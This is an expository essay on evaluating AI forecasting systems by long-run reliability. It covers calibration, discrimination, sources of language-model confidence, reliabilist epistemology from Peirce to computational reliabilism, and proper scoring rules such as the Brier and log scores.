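# Scoring Predictive AI Systems by Long-Run Reliability

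## What exactly is scored when an AI system makes predictions?

An AI system may forecast an election or next month's inflation, or it may answer a factual question and state its confidence in the answer. Answering a factual question works much like forecasting, even though the fact is already settled, because in both cases the system makes a claim, usually with a number attached, and the claim is checked afterwards.

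An evaluator can mark each of an AI system's predictions right or wrong once the outcome is known, or score the system's way of predicting by its performance over many cases. The Forecasting Research Institute took the second approach in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), comparing the long records of AI systems and the best human forecasters, since no single prediction could have shown how the two groups compared.

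### Claims, probabilities and methods

"It will rain tomorrow" is a bare claim, which turns out to be true or false by tomorrow night. Claim-level accuracy is the percentage of such claims that are right. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, works through an invented year in which a forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and no rain on 245. It rains on 82 of the 120 and stays dry on 222 of the 245, so 304 of the 365 claims are right, or 83%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 260 days that year were dry, and a forecaster who predicted no rain every day would have scored 71%.

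"There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" adds a stated probability, a number from 0 to 1, to the claim that it will rain. (Philosophers call the corresponding state of mind a credence.) The 70% means that rain falls on about 70% of days with the same atmospheric conditions, not that rain will cover 70% of the region or last for 70% of the day. Tomorrow will be either wet or dry, so a stated probability other than 0 or 1 cannot turn out plainly right or wrong, as a bare claim can.

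Each number comes from a method, meaning everything that turns a question into a forecast. Methods have tendencies that no single forecast reveals. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts against what fell. It found that The Weather Channel, a television and internet forecaster, deliberately avoided forecasting 50% because the company believed its audience would read that as an admission of ignorance. (It rained about 22% of the time in the paper's data, so 50% is in fact a strong claim.) The paper also noted that the company's human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts for more than six days ahead, so the computer's guidance was published largely unchanged.

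For an AI system, the method includes the model, the prompt, and the news articles or search results the model receives. It also includes some chance, since most models draw their output at random from a range of possibilities. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The system's developers ran it five times on the same 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The probabilities for each question had an average standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across runs, so a forecast of 70% could about as easily have been 66% or 74%.

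Long-run reliability is a property of a prediction method. It is how well the method performs over the many cases to which people apply it. Meteorologists use "reliability" more narrowly to mean the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which most other fields call calibration.

### The vocabulary of scoring

Predictions can be scored only on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome the evaluator knows. "Will the airport gauge record rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. tomorrow?" resolves at 7 p.m., but "Will the weather be bad?" is too vague to resolve clearly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built thousands of resolved questions from news events and discarded those without an unambiguous answer. One asked whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or termination of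 its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. They gave the model only articles published up to January 15 and used later articles to determine the outcome.

Resolving a factual question means grading the answer, and the grading rule can substantially affect measured accuracy. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) graded the same short answers from five language models under a lenient matching rule and then under a strict one that required an exact match. Measured accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower on average under the strict rule.

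The base rate is the share of cases in a set in which the predicted event happens, and it depends on how the question is posed. In the data of Bickel and colleagues, rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour windows that two of the providers forecast, and in about 31% of the 24-hour windows that another provider, CustomWeather, used. Among the 965 questions on which Turtel and colleagues tested their models, 28.5% resolved "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have been right on 71.5% of them without any information about their subjects.

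Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance, however, it rained 84% of the time, which was more often than after its one-day-ahead forecasts of 80%. A gap like that hardly matters for a picnic, but it might change how an electricity company plans.

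A forecaster can be calibrated and still be useless. Someone who announces "22%" every day, in a place where it rains on 22% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A common way to measure discrimination is to randomly pair wet days with dry days and count how often the wet day had the higher probability, with ties counting as half. The "22%" forecaster scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The best model that Turtel and colleagues trained scored about 75% on news questions.

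A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example by giving 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the probabilities. CustomWeather's forecasts from the seventh day on could not be corrected this way, because the spread of probabilities before wet days looked just like the spread before dry days.

A domain is a class of predictions that the evaluator fixes before the outcomes are known, by subject, question type or time horizon. One-day-ahead forecasts of winter rain in the Southeast are a domain, but "the days on which the forecaster did badly" are not, because nobody could have identified them in advance. AI benchmarks also have domains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two types of question in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of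 AI forecasters: "market" questions, which come from prediction markets, and "dataset" questions, which are generated automatically from databases of economic figures, armed conflicts and the like.

### How little one outcome shows

A dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, three in ten days with such forecasts stay dry in the long run. If it rained on every day in a long series of 70% forecasts, that would suggest the forecaster was poorly calibrated.

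A single outcome carries a calculable amount of evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast a series of independent events that each have a 90% chance of happening. Ana correctly gives each event 90%, while Ben gives each 60%. When an event happens, the outcome favours Ana's forecast over Ben's by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. An observer who began with no preference would now trust Ana only slightly more. When an event does not happen, the outcome favours Ben's forecast by 0.4 to 0.1, or 4 to 1, although Ben is the worse forecaster. Ana then needs four successes to make up the loss.

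Over a series these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The average gain for Ana per event is

0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25) ≈ 0.226.

The natural log of 20 is about 3.0, and dividing that by 0.226 gives roughly 13, so it takes about 13 events on average for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in Ana's favour. Luck still has a large effect after 13 events. The odds are about 32 to 1 for Ana if 12 of them happen, but about 5 to 1 if 11 happen. Two or more events fail to happen in 38% of such series.

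This is also an easy comparison, because Ana and Ben are 30 percentage points apart on every event. Real competitors are usually closer. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post on testing forecasting bots, reports a simulation by the forecasting platform Metaculus in which an ideal forecaster, who always gives the true probability, competed against one whose forecasts were off by 12.5% on average. The ideal forecaster won about 92% of 100-question tournaments. The post estimates that an experiment would need about 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

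### Where a language model's probability comes from

A weather service publishes its probabilities, but someone evaluating a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has to decide where to look for them, usually in one of three places.

One source is the model's internal token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Kim and Kang averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens, using the geometric mean so that long answers were not penalized for their length. Another version shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the word "True". Yang, Zhang and colleagues used this version alongside the other two sources in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026).

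*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. An evaluator can instead ask the model to state its confidence after its answer, for example as "80%" or "almost certain". Or the evaluator can ask the same question many times and measure how often the model gives its most frequent answer. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), that answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so the agreement rate is 0.6.

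These three readings do not all measure the same quantity. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the confidence number a model writes down just reflects its token probabilities. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, six measures of token probability together accounted for only 10% of the variation in written confidence, while the network's internal activity just after the end of the answer accounted for 38%. The written number seems to reflect a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

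One problem with token probabilities is that they depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 pairings of a model with a question set, the change reversed which was better calibrated, the token scores or the written probabilities.

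A model's answers to the same question can agree and still be wrong, because the model may repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) pooled the work of 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind current models, but a smaller check on three later Claude models found a similar pattern. Ding also compared all three sources on 50 of the science questions, using the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement tracked correctness slightly better than the other two, but the margin was far too small to trust with so few questions.

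The source of the probabilities is therefore part of the method being evaluated. A good record for the probabilities a model writes down gives no evidence about its token probabilities, so switching from one to the other creates a new system that needs its own test.

### What an evaluator may want to know

Sometimes people only need to know whether a particular claim was right. An editor who has printed a chatbot's answer can decide whether a correction is due by checking that answer against the known outcome, without considering the model's record on other questions.

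A company choosing between two systems needs to know how far it can trust each one in general. Judging that takes many resolved questions, and the share of right answers is only part of it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models gave such poor probabilities that they scored worse than calibrated random guessing. Calibration figures can also mislead. Yang and colleagues imagine two models that both attach 100% confidence to every answer, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points for the better-informed model and 40 for the other, though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

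A user with a particular question needs to know how far to trust the system on questions of that kind. A national average is of little use to a farmer in the Dakotas, for example. Bickel and colleagues measured how much US National Weather Service forecasts reduced squared error compared with a constant base-rate forecast. For one-day-ahead forecasts in the cooler half of the year, the reduction was 52% in the Southeast but only 28% in the region that includes the Dakotas.

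Scoring a system separately on every kind of question leaves fewer forecasts behind each score, which is the same problem as in the example of Ana and Ben. Bickel and colleagues divided their forecasts by nine regions and two seasons, and with 13 million forecasts they still had enough in each of the eighteen groups. An evaluator who divided 200 resolved questions the same way would have about eleven in each.

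## Why judge the method of inference instead of the single conclusion?

Scoring an AI system by its long-run reliability assumes that a way of reasoning can be judged separately from the truth of any one conclusion. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued for this in 1878. He pointed out that every inference belongs to a class of inferences that work the same way. The probability of an inference from A to B is the proportion of cases with A true in which B is also true. This proportion describes the class and doesn't apply to a single inference, because its conclusion is either true or false.

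This idea grew into reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it leads to truth. Most problems for reliabilism come from cases where a good method leads to a false conclusion or a bad method leads to a true one.

### Ramsey's toadstools

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took the idea from Peirce and developed it in "Truth and Probability" (1926). Ramsey wrote only a few pages on the subject, and Tang reconstructs the argument behind them in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*.

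Ramsey thought that the purpose of beliefs is to guide action, so the ultimate test of a single belief is whether it is true. Someone who wants chocolate and believes that the shop sells it will walk to the shop, and will get chocolate if the belief is true. Yet people also call beliefs reasonable or unreasonable, often before they know the outcome. Ramsey explained this by saying that the mind forms opinions by general habits. He thought that people praise a habit if it often leads to truth, and call an opinion reasonable if such a habit produced it.

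False beliefs can be useful too. An overconfident athlete, for example, may run faster. Ramsey dealt with this by counting only the usefulness a belief has because it is true. If hell exists, believing in it is useful because it keeps the believer out. If the belief also keeps the believer out of jail, that is a side effect and has no bearing on whether the belief is reasonable. Tang acknowledges that this definition makes it trivial that useful beliefs are true. The argument therefore depends on a broader claim, that people with truth-finding habits generally get more of what they want than people without them. Tang finds this plausible but does not try to prove it.

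Ramsey's example of a habit is inferring "this toadstool is unwholesome" from "this toadstool is yellow". He held that, for someone with this habit, the best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. If 80% of them are, the best degree of belief is 0.8.

His reason was that a degree of belief of 0.8 leads to the action that would be best if the same situation came up many times and the claim were true in 80% of cases. Suppose eating a wholesome toadstool gains 1 point and eating an unwholesome one loses 2. Eating then gains points on average only if the chance of an unwholesome one is below a third. A forager who puts the chance at 0.3 will eat, expecting a small gain. If 80 of 100 yellow toadstools are unwholesome, that forager gains 20 points and loses 160, while a forager who puts the chance at 0.8 eats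 none and loses nothing.

Only a degree of belief of 0.8 gives the best choice whatever the stakes. A degree of belief of 0.5 would have done just as well at these stakes, but if a wholesome toadstool were worth 3 points, a forager at 0.5 would eat the same 100 toadstools and lose 100 points.

Ramsey wanted the degree of belief to match the actual frequency, whether or not the person knows it. Tang stresses this because others have read Ramsey as asking for a match with known frequencies. On Tang's reading, a forager can think carefully and still have an unreasonable degree of belief, because the toadstools are not as the forager supposes. Ramsey also counted hypothetical cases, since a habit may have had very few real ones. In effect he asked for calibrated habits, though calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful.

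### Goldman and Alston on inference

The best-known version of reliabilism comes from Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives an example of the reasoning behind it. Arthur justifiably believes two things that together entail a third, but he believes the third only out of wishful thinking. That third belief is not justified, even though Arthur has good grounds for it, so its justification must depend on how he came to hold it. Wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. He left the exact proportion vague, but it has to be well over half and need not be 100%.

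Inference needs its own rule because even flawless reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises. Under Goldman's rule, an inferred belief is justified if its premises are justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true conclusions when its premises are true.

Suppose an AI system reads that a central bank has cut interest rates and infers that mortgages will get cheaper, and that inferences of this kind are right 90% of the time when the news is right. If 95% of the news is right, at least 85% of the conclusions will be true. If only 60% of the news is right, that minimum drops to 54%, although the inference is as good as before. An evaluator who only counts true conclusions would blame the system for errors in the news. Running the system again on fact-checked articles would distinguish errors of inference from errors in the news.

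William Alston, whose account Tang compares with Ramsey's, focused on what a belief is based on. The visual experience of a cat in a tree is the ground for believing that a cat is there. On Alston's account the belief is justified if, among similar cases with the same kind of ground, a high enough proportion of such beliefs are true. Similar cases might share the distance from the tree, the quality of the eyesight and the light. (How similar the cases must be is a hard question, known as the generality problem, and it bears on how evaluators should choose domains.)

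Ramsey's proportion covers all yellow toadstools, while Alston's would cover only those that the person believes to be yellow. If the unwholesome ones mostly grow where nobody sees them, a forager will find mainly harmless ones, and 0.8 will be far too high an estimate of the proportion of those that are unwholesome. Alston's count is the better model for scoring an AI system, because users need to know how often the system is right on the questions people actually ask it.

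### When the method and the outcome disagree

A coin toss that happens to pick the winner of a two-way election gives a true conclusion but doesn't justify it, because such tosses are right only half the time. A lucky guess at a general rule is harder to dismiss. If all yellow toadstools are unwholesome, someone who knows nothing about toadstools but guesses that any yellow one is unwholesome will be right every time.

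Tang discusses two replies. The first is Ramsey's, that we sometimes have to look past a habit to the wider habit of forming such habits, and people who guess the properties of things from their colours will usually be wrong. The second is that a reliabilist can require the habit to be sensitive to the facts. The guesser would have said the same thing if most yellow toadstools had been harmless, so the guess deserves no credit. A program that always answers "no" to forecasting questions is lucky in the same way, because its high score would become low if each question were reworded so that "yes" meant the event would not happen.

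A well-made prediction can also fail. Reliabilism allows for this because Goldman's threshold permits some errors, just as a calibrated 70% forecast of rain allows for dry days. The failure still counts in the forecaster's record, and if the forecaster keeps blaming bad luck, that record will eventually show that luck doesn't explain the failures.

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. BonJour judged that Norman is not justified in believing this, even though a perfectly reliable process produced the belief.

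Goldman later replied that people judge a belief by comparing the process that produced it with mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, which they have built up from past track records. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the disapproved list. This may explain why people react to Norman as they do, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Jack Lyons added the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. Norman's power seems to have no such origin, so it fails this condition. But it is hard to see why the origin of a power should matter to someone who only wants accurate answers.

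For AI systems, a more practical answer is to test them on resolved questions, which supplies the evidence about reliability that Norman lacks. Someone who takes an answer from an untested system is in much the same position as he is, however good the system is. His case is a warning against relying on a method whose reliability nobody has checked, so it supports scoring AI systems.

Several philosophers raised a different problem in the mid-1980s. They described people whose perceptions are exactly like ours but are all false, because an evil demon produces them. These people reason as carefully as anyone, and their senses are unreliable through no fault of their own, so it seems harsh to call their beliefs unjustified. Juan Comesaña replied that "reliable" has two readings, one relative to our world, where the victims' methods are reliable, and one relative to theirs, where they are not.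 Others accept that the beliefs are unjustified. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what that person knows, so the victims have less evidence than we do. Lyons, who also takes this side, says the victims' inferences still have conditional reliability, which has some value even if it isn't enough for justification.

Lyons's point also applies well to machines. A forecasting system whose search results are all forged articles is like the demon's victims. It may draw the right inferences from those articles, and its developers might reasonably be proud of it, but nobody should believe its forecasts until someone fixes the search results.

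Someone could accept all of this and still object that a reliable source seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true, just as a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, quote Goldman's reply that a reliable machine makes it more probable that the next cup will be good too, provided the owner keeps the machine. On this view, today's cup is still no better, and the extra value is lost if the owner scraps the machine tonight. Evaluators can accept this limit, because people score forecasters mostly to decide whose next forecast to use.

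### One draw from a pack of cards

Peirce imagined a man who must make a choice he can never repeat, drawing one card from either of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and 1 black, and the other holds 25 black and 1 red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. Anybody would choose the mostly red pack, which gives a 96% chance of happiness instead of 4%. But by Peirce's own account the 96% describes a long series of draws, and the man draws only once. If he draws the black card, knowing that he acted reasonably will hardly console him, and if he draws a red one, he can only call it a happy accident.

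Peirce pointed out that a person who always follows the odds can still do badly over a lifetime. A life contains a finite number of risks, so nobody can be certain that they will average out, and a whole life therefore raises the same problem as a single case. He gave the example of a gambler who doubles the bet after every loss. After losing $1, $2 and $4, the gambler wins $8 and is $1 ahead, and this goes on until a losing streak uses up the gambler's money. Peirce claimed that even an insurance company must eventually meet a run of disasters that it cannot pay for.

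Peirce answered that reasoning from probabilities makes sense only for someone whose interests extend beyond one life, to an unlimited community of thinking beings. A person who cared equally about everyone who might ever face such a choice would want them all to take the mostly red pack, because that rule would save the most people. The man with the cards need not be so selfless himself, as long as he recognises that a selfless person would be reasoning well and makes the same choice. Peirce admitted that nobody can show that the community will last forever, but he thought it was enough to hope that it will. He compared the attitudes that logic requires with St Paul's charity, faith and hope.

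Few people are convinced that this is why the man should take the red pack. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who discussed the puzzle in the 1980s, doubted that someone facing everlasting misery would choose the red pack out of concern for others. He thought that a person ought to do what will probably work, and that nothing more basic explains why.

Like an individual, any real community makes a finite number of choices, so its results might not average out either. Making the series infinite does not help, because its limit stays the same whatever happens in the first million draws and therefore implies nothing about the current draw.

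Ramsey's formula has a similar gap. Tang argues on Ramsey's behalf that someone who keeps choosing based on degrees of belief that do not match the frequencies will almost certainly end up worse off. That is a good reason to adopt a policy, but the man with the cards cannot keep choosing.

One argument for choosing the mostly red pack does not depend on repetition. The cards of the two packs can be paired so that the mostly red pack's one black card is matched with a black card, and the mostly black pack's one red card with a red card. In each of the other 24 pairs, the mostly red pack has the red card and the mostly black pack has the black one. Whichever pair the man draws from, the mostly red pack gives him a card at least as good, and in 24 of the 26 pairs it gives him a better one.

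This argument assumes that rearranging the cards makes no difference, because the man has no more reason to expect his hand to fall in one place than in another. That assigns a probability to a single draw, which Peirce said was meaningless. But it seems better to give up Peirce's restriction than the obvious choice of pack. If degrees of belief can apply to single events, a frequency can guide a single choice as evidence. A man who knows that 25 of the 26 cards are red, and knows nothing else about the draw, should be about 96% confident of drawing red and act on that confidence. Putnam may be right that this principle has no deeper justification.

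The 96% applies only if the man knows nothing else. If he glimpses a black corner as he reaches for a card, it no longer applies. Likewise, a patient deciding about an operation can use an AI system's record on similar patients, unless the patient knows something that makes this case different.

### Trusting an algorithm that nobody can check

A colleague can ask a human forecaster for reasons and go through them, but no one can go through every step of a large computation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter to its justification. Durán and Formanek distinguish two ways this can happen. The person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to check them all in a finite time. If justification required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing the results of a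 big simulation.

Their answer is computational reliabilism. A researcher who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified, even without having followed the computation. To establish that the simulation is reliable, Durán and Formanek look to four sources:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
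- robustness analysis, which looks at whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successful and failed implementations
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

On Goldman's theory, a process can justify a belief even if no one knows that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on this point. They want researchers who call a checking procedure reliable to give reasons for saying so. Those reasons may rest on further methods that need support of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

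In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: the system's technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into it, and the scrutiny of its results by a wider community. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. In Durán's view, that suggestion deserved more trust because the system's data encoded known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Outside researchers then objected that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team took this into account.

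Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that it ranked a criminal's photo above a non-criminal's about 95% of the time. Durán mistakenly takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. He objects that the network has no connection to anything researchers know about crime, and that developers can tune a system until its accuracy looks impressive.

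The best reason for a strict reliabilist to care about any of that, even if the predictions are right, is that the score covers only one collection of photos, in which "criminal" meant someone convicted of a crime or wanted for one. Research on crime gives strong grounds to doubt that the same facial cues would work on other people. Understood this way, Durán's indicators are evidence about how a system will do on cases its record does not yet include, not a standard that competes with long-run reliability.

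Humphreys has objected that a system can have a good success rate and still make errors bad enough to destroy trust. Suppose a face-recognition system with an excellent record of identifying suspects places an innocent person at a crime scene. This one error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be enough to stop calling the system reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes the objection seriously and traces such errors to indicators that were inadequate, incorrect or missing.

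The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is one of his examples. Its guidance software produced a number too large for the space available to store it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Durán notes that formal verification would have caught the mistake. That explains this failure well, but a system can pass every sensible check and still make a rare, disastrous error. A simpler response to Humphreys is that a plain count of true and false outputs ignores how much harm each error does, so people with a lot at stake should weight the errors accordingly or demand a higher success rate.

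Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, agree that the required rate should rise with the stakes. But they argue, against computational reliabilism, that the person and the machine together must be reliable, because people form beliefs by reading the machine's output. Their example is a robot that helps police explore places that may contain a dirty bomb. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could enter a contaminated laboratory believing it is safe.

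The officer therefore needs reasons for trusting the robot, and its reliability alone does not supply them. This is the same problem Norman faced, with more at stake. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen sees a related gap in the literature, where some accounts deal with the opacity of AI systems and others with who counts as an agent when people depend on machines, but none deals with both.

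A published record of scored predictions gives users a reason to trust a model that they can inspect without understanding how the model works. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users will need more help, and propose independent certifiers who test the system along with the people who will operate it. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them, because it is hard to know which errors to look for without some idea of how the system works. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency, but the certifiers can read the documentation instead of the police officer.

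## Which scoring rules make honest probabilities the best report?

A published record is a poor guide if the forecaster could have improved it by reporting probabilities it did not believe. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting 50% because of its audience, but a badly chosen scoring rule can cause similar distortions on its own.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The expectation uses the forecaster's own belief, so the definition applies even when that belief is mistaken. For an AI system, "belief" can mean its best estimate from its training and inputs.

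The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general property clearly in 1956.

### Why the obvious score fails

The simplest way to score a probability is the linear score, which measures how far the probability is from the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Reporting 0.7 gives an error of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry, so the expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 1 gives an error of 0 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, so the expected error is 0.30, and the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain than by reporting the honest probability.

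Someone who believes p and reports q has an expected error of p + q(1 − 2p). If p is above one half, the error falls as q rises, so the best report is 1; if p is below one half, the best report is 0. A forecaster minimising this error would therefore stop giving useful probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, acknowledge the linear score's intuitive appeal but show that it is improper.

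A rule that counts how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can't improve their expected score by reporting a different number, but they would expect the same score from reporting 51% or 99%.

### The Brier, log and spherical scores

Three strictly proper rules are in common use. With q for the stated probability, they are:

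- **Brier score:** (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Lower is better.
- **Log score:** ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0.
- **Spherical score:** q/r if the event happens and (1 − q)/r if it does not, where r = √(q² + (1 − q)²). Higher is better.

A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of

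p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the only best report. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so it peaks at q = p. The expected spherical score is the length of the arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) times the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). This is greatest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only when q equals p.

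When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the log and Brier scores can also rank the same two forecasts differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the second forecaster gets the better log score, having given more probability to what happened. The first gets the better Brier score, because it also counts the probabilities of the other results and the second forecaster put a lot on a draw. MacKay finds it rather unfair to score probabilities of things that did not happen. This problem disappears when there are only two outcomes, since one probability then fixes the other.

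Evaluators also use different versions of the Brier score for such questions. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study that trained a language model to search for news and forecast events, adds up the squared differences over all the options. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, averages them. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 by the first method and 0.25 by the second, so Brier scores from different benchmarks may not be comparable.

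### One curve behind every proper rule

In 1971 the mathematician Leonard Savage described a way to graph any proper rule. The graph is easiest to follow when higher scores are better, so this example uses the Brier score with a minus sign in front. The horizontal axis shows the forecaster's belief p, from 0 to 1, and the curve's height at each belief is the score that an honest forecaster with that belief expects. For the negated Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and dips to −0.25 in the middle.

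*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows how to recover the scoring rule from the curve by drawing a tangent, a straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability. The line's height at the right edge of the graph is the score if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the score if it doesn't. For a report of 0.7, these scores are −0.09 and −0.49. At any probability in between, the line's height is the score that a forecaster with that belief would expect from the same report.

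The curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl, so each tangent lies below it except where the two touch. Any report that differs from the forecaster's belief therefore has a lower expected score than an honest one. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of −0.21, the height of the curve at 0.7. If they report 1 instead, they expect −0.30, the height at 0.7 of the tangent that touches the curve at 1.

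Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex curve. There are infinitely many such curves, and so infinitely many strictly proper rules.

The Brier, log and spherical scores differ in how sharply their curves bend, which determines how heavily they penalize a small error. MacKay gives the curvature as 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. The log score therefore penalizes a small error in a probability near 1% about 25 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. The spherical score penalizes a small error almost three times as heavily near 50% as near 0% or 100%.

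Because of the bowl shape, learning more also improves a forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster gives every day a 50% chance of rain, then learns to tell which half of the days have an 80% chance and which half have a 20% chance. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that under any strictly proper rule, the better informed of two forecasters has the better expected score if both make the best use of what they know. But real forecasters seldom do, and different proper rules can rank them differently.

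### Scores as averages over decisions

Like Ramsey's forager, other people who act on probabilities have thresholds that depend on their stakes. If a town loses nine times as much by leaving an icy road untreated as by treating a road that doesn't freeze, it should treat the road whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. For each threshold, we can score a forecaster by the losses of a user who follows the forecasts. Given what the forecaster believes, an honest probability falls on the correct side of every threshold, so reporting it gives the best expected score for all these users at once.

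*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that practically every proper score is a weighted average of such losses over all thresholds, and that these scores differ only in their weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. Conversely, every decision that depends on a forecast generates a proper score of its own (Foster and Hart, 2026, *Proper Calibeating*), so choosing a scoring rule means deciding whose decisions matter most.

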